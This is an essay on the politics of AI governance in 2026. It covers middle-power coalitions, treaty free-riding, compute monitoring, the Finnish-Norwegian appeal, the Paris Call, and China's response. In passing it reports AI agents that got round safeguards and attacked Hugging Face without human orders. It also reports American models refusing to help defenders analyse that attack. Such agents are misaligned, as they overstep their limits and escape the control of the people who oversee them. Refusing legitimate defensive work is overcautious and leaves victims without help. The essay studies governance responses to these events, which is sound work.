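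Threats seem to lose force with repetition. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) and Flash.gr, both again citing Politico, report that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump by late November, after his party had lost the midterm elections. France, Denmark, Spain and Italy back the digital tax, but EU taxes need unanimity, and Ireland opposes it while Luxembourg has doubts. Trump also cannot always act at once. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that the law he now relies on for many tariffs requires an investigation, which can take several months.

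The United States could also withdraw its AI. In June 2026 it revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author used to work on AI policy at the White House. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Washington meant these measures to prevent misuse, but they showed other countries how suddenly it could cut them off. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an August essay, writes that officials were considering restricting frontier models to trusted partners, though he notes that they often half-reverse such moves. (Anthropic released an updated Fable in September.)

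These restrictions are also some evidence against the charge that the United States is reckless, since the government was willing to hold back a product it thought dangerous. But the Hyperdimensional essay says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The restrictions also applied only to release, as LaForge and Orr's tests do.

Withdrawing AI would do less damage to a coalition that had already refused to buy it than to countries that want to keep buying once the systems pass a test. It would do the most damage to countries that have rebuilt their hospitals and banks around American software.

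A threat from Washington to withdraw military protection would frighten allies even more. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week, until Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Japan or Poland might well decide that a neighboring army was a more urgent danger than an uncertain AI disaster. Using the threat too often would weaken it, because allies that expect to lose American protection anyway have less reason to obey.

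### Why each country would rather the others paid

Even countries that agree about the danger may fail to act together. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty, and each would lose 4 by joining, through reduced trade and American retaliation. If at least six join, the leader slows down, and the lower risk of disaster is worth 10 to each country, including any that stayed out. Each country gains 6 overall if all ten join and nothing if none do.

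The table shows one country's choice. In the second-to-last column, the treaty has an added clause that keeps it from taking effect until six countries have signed. In the last column, the treaty also gives members a benefit worth 5, such as access to shared chips.

| Other countries that join | Stay out | Join | Join, with a minimum of six | Join, with the minimum and a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
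| 0 to 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 to 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Under the plain treaty, the country should join only if exactly five others do. If fewer join, it loses 4 by joining and the leader does not slow down. If more join, the leader slows down anyway, so the country can stay out and keep the full 10. It cannot be sure how many others will join, and if every country expects the rest to stay out, none will sign.

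The minimum-membership clause removes the risk of contributing to a failed treaty, but not the temptation to let others contribute, since a state still gets 10 by staying out and only 6 by joining. The likely result is a treaty with six members and four free-riders, after a long dispute over which states may stay out. With the benefit for members added, joining is at least as good as staying out in every row. Cutting outsiders off from trade has the same effect as rewarding members, so the export controls proposed by Amadori and colleagues would also help.

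The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both devices. It could take effect only once at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Nearly every country joined. But the United States wanted that treaty, and its chemical companies could sell substitutes.

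A minimum also helps less if it is too low. In the example, if a treaty took effect with four members, each would lose 4 and gain nothing until two more joined. Amadori and colleagues think that a coalition with 20% of the world's output and population would put meaningful pressure on a superpower, but they rely on it growing from there.

The leader can also try to break up the group. If all ten countries have joined and receive the benefit, a country that leaves falls only from 11 to 10, so tariff relief worth slightly more than 1 could persuade it to leave. The same offer would work on three others. The fifth to leave would end the treaty and lose 11, so the leader would have to offer it slightly more than 11. The leader could therefore undo a slowdown worth 100 to the ten countries by offering a little over 15 in total. Setting the minimum at ten would end free-riding, but then the leader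 would need to win over only one country. A heavy penalty for leaving would make the treaty harder to break, but it might also deter countries from signing.

### Governments that would rather have the AI

These proposals assume that governments want the leader to slow down. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that appeals to the global good will persuade them. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Leicht, urges safety campaigners to focus on national interests instead of global governance. According to a summary of the argument in the forum discussion *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, campaigners who ask their own country to sacrifice its interests lose influence on subjects where they could be useful, such as coping with AI's effects at home.

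Other advice to middle powers also avoids confronting the leader. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada use AI in farming, shipbuilding and health care instead of trying to build the most powerful systems. Forethought, a research group, suggests trading chip supplies for access to frontier AI, which would use the same leverage that Amadori and colleagues propose, but to build closer ties with the leader. C. Raja Mohan, in Foreign Policy's *Middle Powers Can’t Shape the Global Order* (2026), argues that cooperation can make middle powers less dependent on the great powers but gives them little influence over a world those powers dominate.

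Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has warned middle powers that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Yet at the G7 summit in June 2026, he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A policy adviser told BetaKit that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that Canada needed a coalition to gain the leverage to make people listen.

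MIRI's researchers reply that a grave enough danger overcomes such doubts. MIRI's *The Coalition* recalls that Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. But Germany had already invaded much of Europe, and nobody in London needed persuading that it was dangerous. There is no comparable proof that an American laboratory is dangerous if it has not had a serious accident. The example supports the narrower claim that governments would accept the drawbacks of a coalition if they were convinced of the danger, and few seem to be.

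Ordinary Americans may be easier to convince. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites a poll in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A foreign coalition might therefore find support inside the leading state, unless a tariff war turned the subject into a matter of national pride.

### The closing window

Governments that wait to be convinced may find that restraint has become impractical. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. Such a regime is feasible today because a few factories make nearly all the best chips and large data centres house most of them. Barnett looks for developments that would make it impossible.

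One is that training keeps getting more efficient. He cites estimates that the computing needed to train a given model falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 in a little over six years, and at the fastest, in less than two. An embargo on advanced machinery has little force if a dangerous project needs so few chips that it can run in a basement.

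Somebody might also train a catastrophically dangerous model before any restraint begins. Inspectors would then have to watch small groups of chips as well as the big data centres, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone.

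Political changes could also end the opportunity for restraint. Economies may come to depend on AI, and the companies that sell it may gain enough influence to block restrictions. Barnett also worries that countries may become less clearly aligned with Washington or Beijing. He thinks restraint could plausibly grow out of an agreement between the two, with each bringing in its allies, which would be harder if those allies were more independent.

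He admits that nobody can say when it will be too late, and concludes that governments should prepare now. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, and developing ways to check what chips are doing. These measures would not halt AI, and he expects them to cost relatively little, so they are easier to defend than an embargo to a government that is unsure about superintelligence. They would still need the United States to cooperate, since most of the chips are there.

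His advice conflicts with the case for independence. He would prefer countries to rent computing power from a few large data centres rather than buy their own chips, because scattered chips are hard to monitor. Most middle powers would then keep renting from American companies, whose service the US government could cut off in a dispute over safety.

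## How other governments organised in late 2026

In the last four months of 2026, governments outside the United States and China signed statements and held meetings on AI safety and began planning an agreement for 2027, but they did not try an embargo.

| Initiative | Governments | Companies | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier AI, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | None signed | None |
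| UN Security Council briefing, 23 September | The Council's 15 members, including the United States and China | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke | None from the briefing itself |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 18 leaders by the time of the Bridgetown summit | Seven at the start | None |
| Bridgetown summit, Barbados | Barbados and the UN were the hosts | Microsoft spoke | None |
| British plan for the G20, November 2027 | Meant for the whole G20 | Would largely supervise themselves at first | Undecided |

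### Who signed in September

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders mention AI systems that had recently got round safeguards and broken into real systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that year. They ask for three things:

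- Companies should test their models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

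The leaders describe the testing as "mandatory", but none promises a law requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not define capability levels.

Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official text has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and both Stubb and Finland's prime minister signed for Finland. Stubb's Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 a day later, probably by counting Finland twice, unless another country had joined overnight. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, not for the European Union's 27 member states, of which only eight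 signed.

| Relation to the United States | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NATO allies | Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye | 11 |
| Ally under another defence treaty | Australia | 1 |
| Security partners without a defence treaty | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Others | Ireland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa | 4 |

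Twelve of the 20 are American treaty allies. (Bahrain and Kenya are "major non-NATO allies" in American law, but that status does not commit the United States to defend them.) Kazakhstan is formally an ally of Russia. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The 20 signatories produced roughly 15% of the world's output in 2025 and had about 6% of its people, by international estimates. Amadori and colleagues wanted their treaty against superintelligence to take effect only once its members accounted for 20% of each.

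### The leaders' stated motives

Støre's alarm came largely from the AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned in early September about the speed of development. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that his government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried his remark five days before the appeal. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he also compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb said that states could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice.

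The arms companies in Støre's comparison have admitted that they are losing control, and a responsible government would intervene. They are not planning to attack anyone, so his complaint is close to one of recklessness. He made it about AI companies before he said anything about Washington.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes how Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Leaders and their aides told the Journal that the United States seemed reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that was lifting its stock market and economy. Støre was blunter about Washington once the appeal was out, and said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

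Carney had wanted something similar before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though the breaches probably made the idea more urgent. In June he said that governments should share defences, agree on common standards and not release powerful models before others were ready, according to ANI's *Carney: G7 Summit Could Weave New World Order* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, he compared a forum for AI standards to the Financial Stability Board, an OpenAI official told reporters, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*. The G20 created the Board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney once chaired it.

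They may have mattered more to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whose office had learned of the Medicare breach only two days before the appeal came out with his name on it.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days earlier he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The UN had already begun some of the work that the signatories wanted to build on. All 193 member states had met in Geneva that summer to discuss AI governance, with a first report from a new scientific panel available to them, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

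### The Security Council and the American refusal

France, which had not signed the appeal, asked the Security Council to take up AI during the same week. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek version of the Journal's article, reports that both men called for a global body to set AI standards. Amodei also proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system of evaluations to track AI progress worldwide. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, also spoke at the UN that day. Although his company had suffered the largest known breach, he warned against basing decisions about AI on fear and asked the companies building it to be more open.

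The Security Council is one of the few international bodies that can give states binding orders. But the United States is one of five permanent members that can veto them, and its government already opposed global controls on AI. On the Saturday before the appeal, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). He told the UN on 22 September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House head of science and technology policy, said that fast progress was no reason to restrict the technology with new structures of global governance. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, which had signed the appeal, also had seats on the Council in 2026, but no veto.

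The American companies were divided. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body for the United States, modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves. Developers would voluntarily submit new models for evaluation up to 30 days before release. Some Trump administration officials liked the idea, but according to the Journal it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it. The foreign leaders therefore agreed with several of America's biggest AI companies and disagreed with its president, which fits poorly with the view that they were resisting American power.

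### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting of governments and AI companies, which produced the Paris Call. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. They promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as malicious use, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

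The prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part, although their countries had not joined the September appeal. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer technical cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor AI models in different ways. Stubb confirmed Finland's support. Libnanews names no American or Chinese official among the participants.

The Paris Call goes beyond the White House accord of September by including a public directory and the ability to interrupt a model. Both measures could help foreigners if companies take them seriously, but the Call, like the accord, is not enforceable in court.

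Barbados and the UN then hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX. In a video message, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a country's market. Of all the leaders' proposals, this came closest to a penalty for carelessness. It resembles LaForge and Orr's plan to make safety tests a condition of market access, although no government has yet announced such a rule for the Paris Call.

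At the close of the summit, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, seemed at least as worried about who held power as about accidents. Guterres said power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that two countries and a few companies held the ability to turn AI into a weapon. Mottley thought only governments willing to legislate could limit this. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that AI was in some ways advancing faster than safety measures, but wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries.

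In mid-November, Carney was still warning that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

### Why Britain stayed out, and what it plans for 2027

Britain's absence in September was surprising because the country had held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and has one of the world's best-known institutes for testing AI models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called the absence noticeable. Yet the same week, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that he wanted to lead the way to a global agreement.

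The most likely explanation is that Britain wanted to be a go-between. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Wall Street Journal said Britain was trying to be an honest broker between the two AI superpowers. In September, King Charles received executives from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance. Signing an appeal that Washington did not want to join would have made that role harder.

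Britain also risked losing access to American models, which its AI Security Institute can test before release only if the companies let it. The institute told members of parliament in September that Anthropic had not made Mythos 5.1 available for advance testing to it or to any other safety agency outside the United States. That might have given Britain a reason to complain, but it also showed how easily Britain could lose its access.

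Burnham described his plan to a parliamentary committee shortly before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Enikos.gr, summarising a Politico article, lists his four principles:

- human control of AI
- openness about what AI laboratories discover
- independent verification of how developers manage risk
- making the most of the technology's benefits

He hopes the G20's leaders will agree on a "compact" at their Manchester summit in November 2027, though he told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Officials usually settle a summit's aims in their first meetings, which run from December or January to March.

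Some British officials see international agreement on AI coming in two stages. Countries would first agree on technical standards, with AI companies largely supervising themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One person involved said Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. A member of parliament from Burnham's party called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

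Burnham had only recently taken an interest in AI. One official thought he had cared nothing about it when he took office that summer. People close to him credit Carney, Macron, intelligence officers and the king, among others, with changing his mind. A source told Politico that a large cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, a week before the hearing, had convinced him the matter was serious. Some officials thought, more cynically, that he simply needed some news for a 90-minute appearance.

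### Power, intentions or carelessness

In the September text, the signatories worry about systems that escape tests and break into computers, and about development that moves faster than anyone can manage. The text does not mention the United States. Leaders connected these worries with the US government only in interviews, where they described it as reluctant to act rather than hostile.

However, official texts are polite, and many of these governments had reason to fear American intentions. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, though he dropped the threat within days. Five of the eight (Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway) signed in September (63%), compared with only six of the other 23 non-US NATO members (26%). If the eleven NATO signatories had been chosen at random, there would have been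 about an 8% chance of including at least five of the threatened countries.

That is suggestive, but the signatories were not a random group. Three of the five countries are Nordic, and Støre and Stubb would naturally call Nordic governments first. Britain and France were also among the eight, and they pursued their own plans. The threats may have made it easier to act without Washington, but they do not explain why the leaders asked for safety tests, which would do nothing to protect Greenland.

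Fear of American power is easier to document, especially in the Netherlands after Washington cut off Anthropic's Fable model in June. Four days after the cut-off, two Dutch members of parliament proposed a motion that the supply of AI should not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries (Klos and Dassen, 2026, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*). The Dutch government later confirmed that Dutch and European users had lost access abruptly because of a domestic American decision in which Europe had no say (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*). According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government's international AI strategy aims to reduce dependence on other countries and reach agreements on managing risks.

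Norway and Canada had already agreed in March to develop AI capacity of their own and depend less on others for strategic technology (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). Norway's digital minister said the country wanted robust options from trusted allies such as Canada (Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI*, 2026). Norway still cooperated with the United States, and on 6 May it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals (Norwegian Government, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*, 2026).

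Trade may have influenced Canada's search for other partners. CityNews' *Carney says he had several talks with Trump during G7* (2026) describes tense talks in June over whether to extend the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico. A government in a trade dispute benefits from having partners elsewhere. Yet Carney spoke to Trump seven or eight times at the G7 summit, with AI among the subjects, and reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. He seems to have looked for other partners after the United States failed to lead one, although the trade dispute may have hastened this.

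### Soft balancing, risk management or talk

These efforts were arguably soft balancing. A group of weaker states coordinated by text message, went to the UN over the leading state's objections, and called for an institution that would limit what that state's companies could do. Trump denounced the idea as a globalist plan. Macron wanted to use market access as leverage, and a person close to the British plan saw it as a contest that middle powers could win. The Journal called the group an "emerging alliance" in a headline.

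Other motives would produce the same acts, a difficulty also raised in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*. Asking what the leaders would do if the United States became very careful with AI but stayed just as powerful helps to tell the motives apart. A government balancing against American power would keep resisting, while one worried about accidents would have what it wanted. The September demands almost entirely reflect worry about accidents, since nobody would need a new institution to examine a laboratory that already let in independent inspectors and reported its mistakes. The agreements on computing power and independent AI reflect balancing, because they would be worth having even if the United States were careful. Norway, Canada and the Netherlands were doing both, through separate documents and often through separate ministries.

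Risk management therefore describes the joint initiatives better. The leaders wanted inspections, shared incident reports and common standards, much as Wallander and Keohane would expect. They left the appeal open for other countries to sign, and Macron brought American companies into the Paris Call. Carney and Støre took their models from financial regulation and nuclear energy, where states manage dangers that nobody intends.

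But the United States supported both of those models from the start. President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and the United States helped set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 as a member of the G20. An institution for AI would have to begin without the United States, whose companies it most needed to inspect. The Journal reports that many analysts doubt a standards body would achieve much without American and Chinese support. Agreeing standards directly with willing companies would bypass the White House for a while.

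Others think the leaders were mostly talking. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already use existing laws on AI and hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct. Most of the September signatories have no leading AI company under their jurisdiction, but Germany and the Commission can use European law.

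A government's signature on a statement that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of how worried it is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government seriously fears an AI disaster. If 90% of frightened governments would sign such a statement, and 60% of unworried ones would too, a signature raises that chance only to 60%. If signing meant closing a market to untested American AI, perhaps 60% of frightened governments and 10% of the others would sign, and a signature would raise the chance to about 86%. The September appeal required no sacrifice, and neither did the Paris Call, at least from governments.

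Such talk can still be useful. Chatham House called the appeal "just a call to action" but thought it might show middle powers building the networks they need to coordinate. Nehru's call for a halt to nuclear tests was also only talk, and it proved useful, but the test ban treaty took another nine years. Burnham thinks even one year is too long for AI.

### The five questions

These governments saw a danger, and many saw a larger one than Australia did in the Medicare breach. The September signatories wrote of "serious risks to safety and security", and Guterres used the word "existential". This makes late 2026 a better test of Walt's theory than Chernobyl, which took most governments by surprise. But some leaders talked about losing control of AI and others about cyberattacks or the power of a few companies, and a government can sign a general appeal for any of these reasons.

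America's allies signed more readily than its rivals, the opposite of what one would expect from a coalition against American power. Norway, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, two of which led the effort, all border Russia and so have an unusually strong interest in American protection. They are very unlikely to have thought that they were siding against Washington, or that Washington would see signing as abandoning the alliance. China stayed out and was meanwhile arranging a dialogue on AI with the United States.

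The leaders chose appeals, voluntary promises and plans for an institution, nearly all of which need cooperation from the companies or from Washington. No government threatened its alliance with the United States, and Macron's condition for market access remained a suggestion.

Countries could complain at little risk by signing a text that did not mention the United States. According to the Journal, Trump rejected the idea of global control but threatened nobody for supporting it. Britain might have lost more by signing, including influence with Washington and access to unreleased models, so the absence of its signature is poor evidence that it was unworried. Støre took a slightly larger risk by criticising Trump, whom he identified by his office, in an American newspaper the day after Trump's speech.

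The American government did not change its position on global rules. It signed the voluntary accord with six companies eight days after the September appeal from Oslo and Helsinki, but American executives and legislators had been pressing for safeguards for weeks, which is a simpler explanation for the accord. The companies made new promises in Paris, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both been asking for common standards for months, so they were already inclined to make such promises.

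## How China has responded to an American lead

China did not sign the September appeal for control of frontier AI, although it is the state best able to balance against the United States. It has the world's second-largest AI industry, its own nuclear weapons, and no American alliance to lose. It also has more reason than Norway or Australia to distrust Washington. If it resists American AI, it may fear an accident, American power, or both.

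### What Chinese officials have said

On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and others to slow AI development. Amodei had also described Chinese AI as a threat to American national security. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "threat narratives", confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. *China* (2026), published by the Brazilian site Acessa, reports that he added that China already regulated AI under its own laws and would work with other countries on cyber risks. Trump criticised the same executives that day, saying that slowing down would help China.

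Later official statements were mostly about exclusion. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for more dialogue on AI and opposed treating too many subjects as matters of security, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said, according to China News Service (2026), that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI. None of these statements accused the United States of carelessness.

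ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that state-run accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, promoted a hashtag saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model. A newspaper published by the science ministry was more sober, explaining that the agents had attacked Hugging Face without human orders and asking how developers could detect such behaviour in time.

Chinese media also publicised the role of GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Hugging Face used it to analyse the attack after American models refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the model had "saved the day", but ChinaTalk concludes that it mostly helped to investigate the attack afterwards. *Chinese open-source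 model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) used the incident to argue against shutting China out, quoting Chinese experts who said that blocking technology could not deal with global AI risks.

Chinese officials therefore spoke of something closer to a bid for dominance than to carelessness, while Chinese media spoke of both. The ministry may have avoided calling American companies reckless because the timing was poor. Xi Jinping met Trump in May, September and November, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

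### Carelessness and ambition from a distance

Much of what Beijing can observe would look the same whether the United States was careless or wanted to dominate.

| What Beijing sees | If the leader is careless | If the leader wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Secret research | Companies are hiding methods from competitors and mistakes from customers | The government is hiding how close it is to winning |
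| Talk of winning | Fear of coming second makes it hurry | Victory would let it dictate terms |
| Limits on chip exports | It is protecting a lead it is afraid to lose | It is denying others the means to resist |
| Voluntary safety rules | It does not take the danger seriously | It will not let safety slow it down |

Trump has often talked about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". An official could mean by this that American companies should sell the most software, as any country wants for its own industries, but a Chinese general would be unwise to assume so.

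Export controls also fit a third possibility, that a careful leader is restricting chips to lengthen its lead and spend the extra time on safety, as Aschenbrenner recommended. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing could not tell from the restrictions alone which kind of leader it faced.

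A government that planned to dominate others with AI would need the AI to obey it, so it would have good reason to take care over control and little reason to publicise its failures. By this test, the 2026 breaches look more like carelessness than part of such a plan. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack in Chinese as well as English, and so did METR and Redwood Research, which investigated it independently. But those were companies and researchers, while the chip restrictions came from the government, so their openness is weaker evidence of what the government intends.

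The United States could be both careless and ambitious, in which case China could hardly share safety research with it without also strengthening a rival.

### Whether China is racing

American officials often justify haste by pointing to China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues broadly agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Some Americans may sincerely believe in the race, while others exaggerate it. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour them over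 foreign competitors.

Chinese policy provides some support for this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. Its target is more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which suggests they don't see them as secret weapons.

Other evidence does suggest that China is competing for the lead. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has said his company aims to build AI that matches people in every area, and Alibaba's chief executive has a $53 billion roadmap to superintelligence. In September 2026 American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of industrial-scale "distillation",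 or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning had not read the allegation but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. If the allegation is true, it shows that the companies are trying hard to keep up, though copying the leader is a slow way to overtake it.

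China's chip purchases are similarly ambiguous. Washington lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. China would presumably have bought the chips anyway if it were in a desperate hurry, but it may be preparing for a long contest and prefer not to depend on its rival.

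China is competing hard in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does not rule one out. Even if the claim that China is racing began in Washington, it could still be true or become true later. In 1960 American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but a decade later the Soviets had more than the Americans.

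### China's proposals for international rules

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. An action plan released the same day called for risk assessments and for countries to share information about threats, but also for shared infrastructure, open models and help for poorer countries. A year later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

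Most of this programme would benefit China even if American laboratories became perfectly safe. A cloud platform for BRICS would reduce its members' dependence on American companies and increase China's influence over them, and a headquarters in Shanghai would help China set the agenda. The proposals on risk assessment and threat reports, and Beijing's repeated demand that AI stay under human control, do address worries about accidents, but they are the smaller part of the programme.

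Openness may also conflict with safety. Anyone can inspect an open model and run it without a foreign company's permission, which is how Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2, but no one can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. China is also a competitor, and its diplomats probably know that Chinese companies gain customers by giving models away.

China can seek influence through its proposals for AI governance and still mean them. The United States promoted the International Atomic Energy Agency partly to shape the nuclear industry, and the agency has been useful anyway. China says it wants AI governance centred on the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly states in the General Assembly. Trump, by contrast, told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though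 he admitted that AI had some bad elements to manage.

### The September agreement

China responded most directly to the risk of accidents in talks with the US government. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first discussion of AI, held in the United States in September alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to Arab 48, Bessent said before the leaders met that the two sides had discussed the behaviour of uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

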